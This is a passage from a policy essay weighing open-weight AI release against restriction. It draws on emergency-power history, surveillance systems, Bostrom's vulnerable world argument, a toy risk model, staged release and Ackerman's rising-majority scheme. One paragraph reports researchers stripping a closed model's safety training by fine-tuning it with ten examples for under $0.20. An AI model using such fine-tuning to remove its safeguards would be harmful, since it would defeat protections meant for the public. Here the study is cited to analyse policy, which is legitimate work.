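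On 14 July 2016, French President François Hollande announced that the state of emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and parliament then extended the state of emergency again. It ended in November 2017, after six extensions.

Two days before France's state of emergency ended in 2017, a new law put milder versions of its main powers into the ordinary legal code. Police now needed a judge's approval for searches, and officials could confine a suspect to a town but not to a house. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them, then made them permanent in 2021, along with the use of algorithms to look for suspicious patterns in communications data.

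France is the clearest of these cases in Higgs's favour, because its government now permanently has powers that it lacked in normal times in 2015. But the powers shrank considerably before they became permanent, as he also predicted. Hollande had also proposed writing the state of emergency into the constitution and stripping convicted terrorists of their citizenship, but he gave up in March 2016 when the two houses of parliament could not agree.

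### The push to weaken encryption

In August 2015, a senior American intelligence lawyer advised colleagues to keep their options open on encryption. He wrote that Congress was hostile to requiring police access to encrypted data, but that this could change after an attack "where strong encryption can be shown to have hindered law enforcement" (quoted in Huq). The Paris attacks came three months later, and the San Bernardino shooting followed in December.

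The FBI could not unlock the work iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, so in February 2016 it got a court order requiring Apple to write software to help. Apple refused, and Google, Microsoft and many other companies supported Apple in court. The day before the hearing, the government said that someone else might be able to open the phone, and it soon dropped the case. Two senators drafted a bill to make companies decrypt data on request but never formally introduced it.

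The officials had a plan, an attack and a sympathetic cause, but they still failed, partly because their evidence was weak. Encryption had not caused the shooting, and the Paris attackers had sent at least one important message as an unencrypted text. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not tried every other option before it went to court. Former heads of the intelligence agencies also defended strong encryption, which made it harder to present the dispute as a conflict between security and privacy.

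The companies' victory did not last. Britain passed a law in 2016 that lets ministers order changes to encrypted services, and Australia passed a similar one in 2018. In early 2025, after a secret British order, Apple stopped offering users in Britain its strongest encryption for stored data. A power that one government fails to get after an attack can be adopted years later in another country, when fewer people are paying attention.

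### Why the outcomes differed

The four cases can't show how often emergency powers last, because some were chosen as exceptions to the ratchet. They do suggest some reasons why the outcomes differed. In Japan, a body independent of the government could refuse a ban. France's parliament could have refused to extend the emergency, but attacks continued during the period when it was voting, and its members would have shared the blame if they had ended the emergency too soon.

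The three countries also differed in whom they blamed. The Japanese blamed one organisation, and Norwegians blamed one man and the authorities that had failed to stop him. Neither explanation required controls on the general public. France faced a network whose members and admirers kept attacking, so officials could argue that the next attacker might be anyone.

An attack with an open-weight model could resemble the French case in this respect, even if the attackers were all dead or in prison. The model would still be on thousands of computers, so nobody could prove that the danger had passed. Officials could reasonably end the emergency once defenders had fixed the weaknesses the attackers used, but they would need to decide in advance that this counted as the end.

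Encryption is the closest precedent for a ban on open weights, because it is also published software that businesses and ordinary people depend on. Organised opposition probably decided the dispute over encryption. Supporters of open weights have similar corporate allies, as the July letter showed, but they might lack a defendant like Apple. A Chinese developer would be a much less sympathetic opponent for the FBI. Investigators might also find saved chats in which the model helped plan the killings, which would be far stronger evidence than a locked phone.

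### AI systems that followed a crisis

Governments already use AI for surveillance and policing, and some of these systems followed a security crisis. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced the history of six:

- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data on residents of Xinjiang in China so that police can pick out suspects
- Sfera, a facial recognition system in the Moscow metro
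- Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza
- Flock Safety's network of licence plate cameras in the United States
- police vans in Britain with live facial recognition
- SlimmeCheck, a system for detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam

They write that a preceding crisis was important for most of the six, but they name only three: the Chinese platform in Xinjiang, Lavender and Flock. The Xinjiang platform fits the pattern best, since it followed deadly riots in 2009 and a market attack in 2014 that killed 31 people. Flock fits poorly, because its founder started the company after thefts in his own neighbourhood, which would not usually count as an emergency.

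The sample also can't show how often a crisis leads to such a system. Sania and colleagues chose systems that existed and had enough public documentation, which excluded crises after which a government built nothing. Their work is more useful for understanding how governments put existing systems to new uses. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro, and by 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Police also preemptively arrested some past protesters before public holidays.

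Four of the six systems are still expanding. Israel has reportedly stopped using Lavender, and Amsterdam formally shut down SlimmeCheck after tests found bias against some groups of applicants. City officials had results showing that SlimmeCheck did worse than the existing process. SlimmeCheck was also still a pilot and had never been presented as protection against violence, so dropping it was easier than ending a programme that officials say is preventing attacks.

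### Governing with fewer people

Emergency measures have usually taken many people to carry out, and those people can resist, demand more money or talk to reporters. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of 16 million. AI could do much of this surveillance with a far smaller staff.

Suppose a country of 50 million people sends two billion messages a day. If one person can read 5,000 messages a day, the government would need 400,000 people to read them all. If an AI model can check each message for a thousandth of a cent, the total would be $20,000 a day. Higgs thought visible costs eventually turn voters against an emergency policy. A system this cheap would avoid much of that pressure because it would never need a large budget that legislators might want to cut.

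Fewer staff would also mean fewer people who could reveal an illegal programme, as Edward Snowden did. If each person who knew about it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be about 63 per cent with 10,000 people involved and about 1 per cent with 100.

The savings are smaller when someone has to act on the results. If the model flagged one message in 100,000, investigators would have to look into 20,000 a day, nearly all of them probably harmless. Xinjiang's government advertised about 100,000 police and security jobs in roughly a year as it built its surveillance system. According to Sania and colleagues, the authorities used fairly simple rules to decide whom to detain, despite the advanced cameras. The system evidently required a very large police force but not the most capable AI.

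South Korea shows why that dependence can matter. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of them were slow to carry out their orders, and legislators got in and voted to end martial law within about three hours. When the constitutional court removed Yoon from office, it credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and the reluctance of soldiers and police officers. Machines that could block the doors in place of soldiers might have changed the outcome that night, though AI that only read messages would not have made much difference.

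In one way, a smaller staff makes an emergency power easier to end. Huq expects the people who benefit from a power to defend it, and a system run by 50 people has fewer employees with jobs to protect than one run by 50,000. Its suppliers would still lobby for it, and it could become hard to remove if other agencies came to rely on its data. Scattered systems can also be hard to shut down. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and no single official can shut down the whole network.

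Whether emergency controls on AI itself outlasted the crisis would depend a lot on how the government enforced them. Software could check cloud accounts and download records for years with little money and few staff. A ban on keeping a model at home would be much harder to maintain, because the government would still need police officers willing to search people's homes.

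## Whether spreading AI widely invites concentration of power

Restricting open-weight models now might prevent a crisis that could leave a country with lasting controls on AI, but it also moves control of AI from many people to a few. Governments should therefore weigh the power a restriction concentrates immediately against the power a crisis might concentrate later.

The argument that openness defeats its own purpose assumes that a few people will use widely available models to cause mass harm, and that governments will respond with broad and lasting controls. It also assumes that restricting models in advance would concentrate less power than the response to a crisis would. This last assumption doesn't follow from the first two, because restrictions could prevent every crisis and still leave a handful of companies in charge of AI.

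### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes the most general argument that widely available technology could force states to watch everyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

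Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's people or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade.

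His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. But a technology could threaten civilization without being that easy to use. If five fairly skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilization probably wouldn't last more than a few years.

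The danger grows quickly with the number of people who have access. If one person in a million would use such a technology for mass murder, a random group of 1,000 people has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including at least one of them, while a group of a million has a 63 per cent chance.

Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one person with a destructive enough technology could still cause a catastrophe. He therefore turns to preventive policing. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings, and officials intervene when something looks suspicious. He expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

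Bostrom also argues that a government that waited for the danger to appear might act too late, because a surveillance system takes years to build. A careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it replaced a worse one begun in a crisis. But he concedes that a system kept on standby would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone could later decide to use it.

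Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he doesn't conclude that such surveillance would be desirable overall. His argument supports only the capacity to stop acts that almost everyone condemns. He also notes that stronger control over citizens may have made past wars bloodier. The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the argument in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). He doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

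No open-weight model is known to be able to cause anything close to what Bostrom defines as devastation. But far less harm can set off a political crisis, as the reaction to the five deaths from the anthrax letters showed. A government could therefore build something like Bostrom's surveillance system in response to a danger much too small to justify it.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

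Wide release would be much less dangerous if it helped defenders more than attackers. In the open letter Microsoft published in July 2026, technology companies argued that many independent teams can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

Dario Amodei replied three days later in a statement from Anthropic. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defenders would need years to respond, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped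 up Covid-19 vaccines.

Amodei's statement supports the claim that open models could be dangerous, but he didn't predict that an attack would lead to emergency rule. He was more afraid that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights. He also opposed banning American businesses from using open models.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the best answer to the biological example. An attacker with good instructions still has to get materials and equipment and learn skills that are hard to put into words. Governments can interfere with those steps without restricting AI.

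On hacking, they point out that automated tools have been better than unaided people at finding software faults for years. Anyone could download these tools, and they became important mainly for defence. Defenders' one lasting advantage was deeper access to the systems they were testing.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines in the early days of the internet. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. The history they describe is therefore more reassuring about the long run than about the next few years, when one week of serious attacks could be enough to cause a political crisis.

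### Whether governments would take control anyway

In *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects the US government to tighten its control over advanced AI one incident at a time. He argues that states have absorbed powerful technologies from tanks to supercomputers, and will not tolerate private control of AI that threatens their monopoly on force.

Leicht thinks open-weight models are only the first models that officials will object to. Officials can easily argue that anyone could train away an open model's safeguards. They can then ask what prevents people from copying a closed model through its outputs, getting around its safeguards or stealing it from a data centre. A company can answer only that these things are unlikely or would take time, which won't satisfy an intelligence official.

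In his account, control begins informally, when companies consult officials before a release because they fear something worse. Once the National Security Agency sees new models early, officials can delay a release by taking longer over the tests, without forbidding it. Procurement rules and pressure on cloud companies come next. Restrictions tend to overreach at first, then soften after protests without disappearing entirely. This resembles Higgs's ratchet, but with many small scares instead of one large crisis.

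Leicht also argues that this control could last, because advanced AI depends on chips and data centres that governments can watch, and a government with the best AI could use it to detect anyone trying to catch up. By contrast, nobody could stop printing presses from spreading across Europe, and governments failed to contain encryption.

Events since August fit this account fairly well. The US government hasn't banned open weights, but two House chairmen have asked for procurement rules against Chinese models. This is weak confirmation, because officials were already discussing such rules when Leicht wrote. His claim that tighter control is inevitable seems too strong, since the government lifted its order against Fable 5 within three weeks. Leicht doesn't welcome the outcome he predicts, and would accept much more misuse if it let more of the world benefit from AI.

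If he is right that officials will want control of closed models too, banning open ones wouldn't satisfy them. His argument therefore supports the prediction that governments will seek control, but not the idea that restricting open weights would stop them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also expect controls to escalate, but they blame the attempt to restrict AI. They argue that the difficulty of making enriched uranium helps governments limit nuclear weapons, while the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals catch up within months. As capable models become cheaper, they write, restrictions would have to become "increasingly draconian". They want governments to invest in resilience, which means limiting the damage from attacks and recovering quickly.

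In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that policymakers who neglect resilience may "be forced to take extraordinary actions". They therefore concede to supporters of restriction that an unprepared government could respond to widespread AI with heavy-handed controls. The two sides differ mainly on whether early limits would prevent such controls or be the start of them.

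In the essay, a measure counts as more extraordinary if it acts on predicted harms, burdens people who didn't cause them, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A ban on open weights before any attack would act on a predicted harm and burden people who didn't cause it. After an attack, the harm would no longer be only a prediction, but officials would be more likely to bypass Congress.

The companies behind the July letter asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but if legislators wait for such harms, they will write the rules when they are most frightened. Leicht cites the PATRIOT Act as a hurriedly passed law that gave the executive too much power. But a hurried proposal can be narrowed before it passes. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The version that eventually passed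 covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

### How restriction concentrates power

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that strict licensing could be more dangerous than the misuse it was meant to prevent. He pointed out that a general-purpose model can do harmful things as well as useful ones, and that nobody can guarantee people will use it safely. A government that insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the model itself away from the public, which leaves most people with only a limited service like ChatGPT.

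The people inside the company still have the full model and can retrain it, study how it works and use it to build a better one, so their advantage grows. Ambitious people try to get jobs at the company or seats on the board that issues licences. Criminals and foreign governments try to steal the weights. Eventually, in Howard's account, only a few companies, officials and thieves have the most powerful technology in the world.

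This argument becomes stronger as AI becomes more capable. It wouldn't matter much who held models that were only slightly better than ordinary software, but exclusive access to models that can do most of the work of a government or an army could be decisive. The same abilities also make misuse more dangerous, so both openness and restriction become riskier as AI improves.

Parts of the essay have aged badly. Howard thought people could evade limits on training by linking their gaming computers, so enforcing the limits would require surveillance of personal machines. But today's largest models need clusters that are much easier to find. He also urged patience partly because two forecasters had put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 per cent, an estimate that now looks far too low.

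Open weights don't eliminate the advantage of the largest companies. A company with 100,000 chips can run thousands of copies of a model when a university can barely run one. Power over AI could therefore become quite concentrated even if every developer published its weights.

Gomes mainly worries about power concentrating in a few countries. Most countries can't train an advanced model, but they can adapt one that someone else has published. If open models disappeared, these countries would have to send their data to foreign companies and accept those companies' terms. Even an American restriction that seemed modest in Washington could leave dozens of governments dependent on a few American or Chinese suppliers.

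Restriction may also improve safety less than it appears to. Gomes describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2024) weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own service for customising models. They needed only ten examples and less than $0.20. GPT-3.5 is old, but the experiment showed that keeping the weights private doesn't protect a model if customers can retrain it.

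Even milder rules could favour large companies. David Sacks called Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He meant that Anthropic was using fear of AI to get rules that only it could easily follow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei had already denied trying to protect Anthropic's business. He had also welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities, from mandatory testing.

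That exemption would protect most small developers, but not a developer whose open model came close to the best closed ones. Only such a developer puts much pressure on the leading companies, so Sacks's objection has some force even if Amodei's motives are good. Its strength would depend on the cost of the tests and who ran them.

### A simple model

A short calculation can show which of these disagreements matter most. Let *c* be the chance that a release policy itself concentrates power, for example by leaving a few licensed companies in control of AI. If that doesn't happen, a crisis could still concentrate power. Let *p* be the chance of a crisis blamed on AI, *s* the chance that a crisis leads to broad exceptional measures, and *r* the chance that those measures persist. The total risk of concentrated power is

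c + (1 − c)psr

These numbers are invented:

| Policy | c | p | s | r | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.088 |
| Restriction that concentrates a lot of power | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.167 |
| Restriction that concentrates little power | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.079 |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 countries that choose openness, power becomes concentrated directly in 50. Of the other 950, 190 have a crisis, 95 of those adopt exceptional measures, and 38 of those keep them. Adding these 38 to the first 50 gives 88 countries with concentrated power.

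If 1,000 similar countries choose the harsher restriction, the restriction itself concentrates power in 150 of them. Another 85 have a crisis, and 17 of those keep exceptional measures in place, for a total of 167. Compared with openness, the harsher restriction halves the chance of a crisis but nearly doubles the total risk. With the milder restriction, the total is about 79, slightly lower than under openness.

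Kapoor and Narayanan would object to using such numbers to choose a policy. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that estimates of AI risk lack a sound basis because there is no useful set of similar past events and no precise theory. They add that even the direction of some effects is uncertain, since restricting AI might make catastrophes more likely.

There is too little evidence for *p*, *s* and *r* to treat 0.088 or 0.167 as a forecast, and even less for *c*. But anyone who prefers one policy because it concentrates less power has already made some judgement about these chances. Writing them down at least shows what they would have to be to justify that preference.

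### When restriction comes out ahead

A country avoids concentrated power only if it avoids both the direct route and the route through a crisis. Let *q* stand for *psr*, the chance that a country which avoids the direct route ends up with lasting exceptional measures. The chance of avoiding both routes is (1 − c)(1 − q). With *c*₁ and *q*₁ for openness and *c*₂ and *q*₂ for restriction, restriction has the lower total risk when

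c₂ < 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₂)

In the example, *q* is 0.04 under openness and 0.02 under restriction, so the break-even point is 1 − (0.95 × 0.96)/0.98, or about 0.069. Restriction is better only if its own chance of concentrating power is below about 6.9 per cent, which is less than two percentage points above the 5 per cent chance under openness.

A simpler version of this rule applies when all the chances are small. A restriction must raise the chance of direct concentration by less than it lowers the chance of crisis-driven concentration. In this example, a restriction that prevented every crisis would still be worse than openness if its own chance of concentrating power were above 8.8 per cent, the total risk under openness.

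The break-even point also depends on how governments respond to a crisis. If *s* were 0.9 and *r* were 0.8, as they might be after an attack that killed thousands, it would rise to about 12 per cent. If better laws halved *s* to 0.25, it would fall to about 6 per cent. People who expect governments to overreact therefore have more reason to restrict models in advance, while a country that can respond calmly can safely allow more openness.

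### What the model leaves out

The milder restriction has only a slight advantage in the example, and a few realistic changes are enough to remove it.

| Change to the example | Openness | Milder restriction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.088 | 0.079 |
| Half of the crises that restriction would prevent happen anyway, with closed or stolen models | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| Open models help defenders enough to cut *p* under openness to 0.15 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
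| Foreign developers keep publishing, so restriction cuts *p* only to 0.18 | 0.088 | 0.094 |

The change involving closed models is plausible because an attacker who can't download a model may find a way around a closed model's safeguards. Leicht notes that the most visible incidents so far have come from closed models at safety-conscious organisations. He thinks this is temporary, because those organisations had the most capable models first. Closed models would cause some crises under either policy. If they caused the same number under both, they wouldn't much affect the comparison between the policies.

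The effect on defenders is harder to judge. Open models may help them against hacking but much less in biology, so using a single value of *p* leaves out an important difference. In this example, if openness reduces the chance of a crisis from 20 to 15 per cent, it does as well as the milder restriction. The July letter gives reasons to think that open models help defenders but doesn't measure how much.

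Foreign releases are probably the biggest difficulty for an American restriction, because the strongest open models come from China. The United States could take on all the risks of concentrating power at home and see only a small reduction in attacks. Amodei acknowledged in his statement for Anthropic that testing would have to be global to be effective, and would have to include even the Chinese Communist Party. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons because China has its own reasons to fear them. A restriction would be much more useful if both countries adopted it than if only one did, but then the two governments would jointly decide what models the rest of the world could have.

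The model also treats every concentration of power as equally bad. Control by three competing companies would be unhealthy, but voters and courts could still act against them. A government that used emergency powers to watch its citizens and cancel elections would be far worse. If lasting emergency rule were five times as bad as the power that a restriction concentrates directly, even the harsher restriction would be very slightly better than openness. This argument for restriction would fail if the restriction itself led to a dictatorship.

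The calculation also leaves out the people an attack would kill. In the example, restriction cuts the chance of a crisis from 20 to 10 per cent. Someone could reasonably accept a greater risk of concentrated power to save those lives, especially if the likely crisis were an epidemic rather than a failure of payment systems. Bostrom expects that even people highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent occasional region-wide destruction.

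### Staged release

Developers have options between publishing a model immediately and keeping it closed forever. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that developers make a model more open as they demonstrate that it is safe. Government institutes and independent specialists would test each advanced model against specific threats, such as an attack on a power grid. Most models could still be open to everyone.

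If a model failed some of the tests but was valuable for research, its developer could give the weights only to approved people. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already share sensitive data this way. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't let them download the weights. If safeguards improved, the developer could later publish the weights.

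In the simple model, staged release might have a *c* of 0.06 and a *p* of 0.12. Its total risk would be about 0.083, between the totals for openness and the milder restriction. The delay would reduce *p* only through what people did during it. Six months would help if hospitals and software companies used an advanced model to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers had it. If they did nothing, the same crisis would probably come six months later. Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly sympathetic to early testing for this reason, and they rate voluntary testing before release as a relatively mild intervention.

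Staged release can easily fail when developers don't follow the same rules. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests that July. Those tests didn't measure the danger Anthropic warned about, so R1 may have been less useful for making weapons. Still, one company's caution can do little to reduce the risk if another publishes a similar model. If such releases brought *p* back up to 0.18, the total risk under staged release would be about 0.094, higher than under openness.

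One dishonest or careless user can also end the restricted stage of a release by leaking the weights. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. A sandbox is safer because users never receive the weights, but they depend on whoever runs it.

Staged release could also turn into permanent restriction. If officials require approval for any model whose hacking ability exceeds a fixed limit, more models will cross that limit each year as ordinary models improve, until nearly every useful new model needs approval. Howard's worry about a powerful licensing board would then apply in full. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

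| | Open release | Restriction | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can hold the weights | Anyone | The developer and perhaps a few licensed users | Approved users first, and later anyone if tests support it |
| Direct effect on power | Spreads it, though owners of large clusters keep an advantage | Gives companies and licensing officials the most control | Depends on who runs the tests and how many models become open |
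| Effect on misuse | Helps attackers and defenders at the same time | Stops some attackers but may send others to closed, stolen or foreign models | Gives defenders a head start if they use it |
| Most likely failure | An attack that leads to panic | A few companies or officials become too powerful to challenge | A rival publishes a similar model, or the temporary stage never ends |

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that compromise can settle the wider dispute about AI. Central control may be necessary if the main danger is an uncontrollable superintelligence, but it may make the danger worse if the main threat is people using AI against one another. Staged release lets governments treat models differently according to each model's capabilities, though it doesn't resolve this disagreement.

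Restricting a model that is no more dangerous than those people can already download would prevent almost no attacks and would still concentrate some power, so open release is clearly better. Delaying the open release of a new model that is unusually good at hacking by a few months could be justified if defenders got access immediately and the developer had to publish a date for reconsidering the decision. The case for withholding weights indefinitely is strongest for a model that tests show could help a small group start a deadly epidemic. Even then, withholding them would do little good unless other developers, including those in China, did the same.

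## Preparing for a crisis without concentrating power

A country can prepare for an attack without first deciding what to do about open-weight models. Its government can make hospitals and computer networks harder to damage, set up a body to investigate attacks, and limit its own emergency powers while people are calm.

### Making attacks less damaging

Faster patching would have prevented much of the damage from WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. WannaCry disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's health service, and those it infected had not installed the fix or were running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. NotPetya used the same flaw a month later, but it also stole passwords, which let it reach computers that had the fix.

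AI makes it more dangerous to delay installing security fixes, because attackers can work out more quickly how to exploit a flaw once the fix is public. If they need five days, a hospital that takes 60 days to install the fix is exposed for 55 days, while one that takes 14 days is exposed for nine.

Installing fixes quickly is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and delayed operations. Hospitals with little money and makers of old equipment resist firm deadlines for patching, though hardly anyone opposes patching in principle. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity included policies on finding vulnerabilities. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced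 AI* (2026), welcomed these policies and wanted Congress to make such protections mandatory.

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous virus. These checks have been easy to evade. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Better software can close some of the gaps. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. The team then helped suppliers fix the programs, which afterwards caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

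Screening DNA orders costs money, and careless competitors can save by skipping it, so many established suppliers would prefer a law that covers everyone. Some researchers dislike the delays. Screening orders would also miss the short pieces of DNA that a growing number of laboratories can make on their own machines.

Public-health readiness would matter most after a biological attack. A modelling study from Imperial College London estimated that having a Covid-19 vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8 million deaths in the first year of vaccination. To move that fast, governments have to pay for research and factories they may never need, and such spending is easy to cut. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the kind developers can adapt fastest to a new virus.

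These programmes could also make a government less likely to overreact. The law professor Bruce Ackerman argues in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that no democratic government can keep popular support after an attack unless it acts to calm panic and prevent another attack. With these programmes in place, officials could reassure people without putting them under surveillance, by handing out vaccines or announcing that most hospitals are already protected.

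### An independent investigator

After an attack, the agencies that failed to prevent it would also be the main source of information about it. A separate investigator could correct them if it had access to the evidence and a duty to publish what it found.

The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, it determines the probable cause of each accident and recommends ways to prevent others. The U.S. Code lets it compel witnesses to testify and hand over evidence, but it can't order an airline to change anything. It therefore gains little power by blaming one cause rather than another.

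In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated for a year, published more than 19,000 pages of evidence and made 50 recommendations. It then said publicly that a House bill fell short of them. Flying has become much safer since the board was created, but better aircraft and training also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to its investigations.

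An investigator of AI incidents could report separately on who carried out an attack, which model they used and whether they needed it, and say how confident it was about each. It could demand records about a particular case from download sites and cloud companies. If it had to publish a preliminary report within a month, officials who had already blamed an open model would know that the investigator might soon contradict them.

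The NTSB's rules would fail for a deliberate attack, the case that matters most here. When the attorney general decides that an accident may have been a deliberate crime, the board has to let the FBI take the lead. A law for AI attacks would need to let both agencies investigate at once, and to let the FBI delay the release of particular evidence but not of the findings about the model.

The United States has also tried a similar board for hacking, the Cyber Safety Review Board. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into government email accounts. The board had no power to compel evidence, and it existed only by executive order. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. Establishing such a board by statute would protect it better, but not completely. The NTSB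 is established by statute, and the White House fired its vice-chairman in May 2025.

The NTSB costs roughly $140 million a year and leads or supports more than 1,000 domestic investigations, according to its budget request. An AI investigator would have far fewer cases but would need specialists whom AI companies pay very well. Companies would worry about lawsuits, and police would worry about losing control of evidence. Leicht favours such an investigator because otherwise the intelligence agencies would work out what had happened and act on it by themselves. He would also give the same powers to organisations outside government, but it would be harder to hold a private body accountable for how it used subpoenas.

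### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman wanted governments to be able to take strong measures for a short time without those measures becoming permanent. He drew partly on the Roman Republic, whose consuls could appoint a dictator in a crisis but could not appoint themselves. A dictator could serve for at most six months. By Ackerman's account, Rome appointed about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none exceeded that limit.

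His modern version, which he calls a "supermajoritarian escalator", lets the executive act alone for a week, or two if the legislature isn't sitting. After that, the emergency ends unless legislators vote to continue it, and each renewal needs a larger majority until the requirement reaches 80 per cent. Suppose that an attack happens on 1 March while Congress is in session, and the president orders websites and cloud companies to stop distributing a model. If every member votes, the sequence looks like this:

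| Period | Approval needed | House votes (of 435) | Senate votes (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 March | President alone | None | None |
| 8 March–8 May | Simple majority | 218 | 51 |
| 8 May–8 July | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| 8 July–8 September | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Every two months from 8 September | 80% | 348 | 80 |

Suppose the Senate always agrees, and support in the House falls from 400 votes in March to 340 in May, 310 in July and 300 in September. The order ends on 8 September, even though 69 per cent of the House still wants it. With simple-majority renewals, it could continue for years. The president couldn't declare a new emergency the next day, because the majority needed would start at 80 per cent and come down only gradually.

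Ackerman's rule suits open-weight models unusually well. Nobody can prove that the danger has passed while copies remain in circulation, but under this rule opponents of an emergency wouldn't have to prove it, because the government would have to persuade more and more people that the danger remained.

He also wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee an emergency, with immediate access to every document. The opposition would propose three candidates to chair each committee, and the majority would choose one. If such a committee had existed in 2006, the government would have found it much harder to hide its reading of section 215 from Congress.

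The main drawback is that a minority could end a measure that was still needed. For example, twenty-one senators could stop a quarantine during an epidemic. Presidents of either party would probably oppose the scheme, as would most congressional leaders who expected to be in the majority.

Ackerman's design might not have ended the French emergency of 2015 to 2017. The National Assembly voted 489 to 26 for an extension after the attack in Nice, and 288 to 32 for another in December 2016. Both votes pass the 80 per cent test if it is based only on votes cast, but the second fails if it is based on all 577 members. Ackerman concedes that his design is meant for occasional attacks, and that no legal structure will protect civil liberties if attacks become too frequent.

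A government that can't get 80 per cent of legislators to extend an emergency can still ask a simple majority to put the same powers into ordinary law, as France's government did in 2017. Ackerman thought a US constitutional amendment was out of the question and proposed an ordinary statute instead. A later Congress could repeal that statute with the usual majorities, so the statute would mainly make such a change more visible.

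### Acting outside the law

In *Chaos and Rules*, the law professor Oren Gross (2003) doubted that any legal scheme could keep emergency powers separate from normal ones. Courts apply emergency rulings to ordinary cases, police use special powers against ordinary criminals, and legislatures eventually write those powers into the criminal code. He also thought constitutional arguments had not greatly constrained governments in a crisis.

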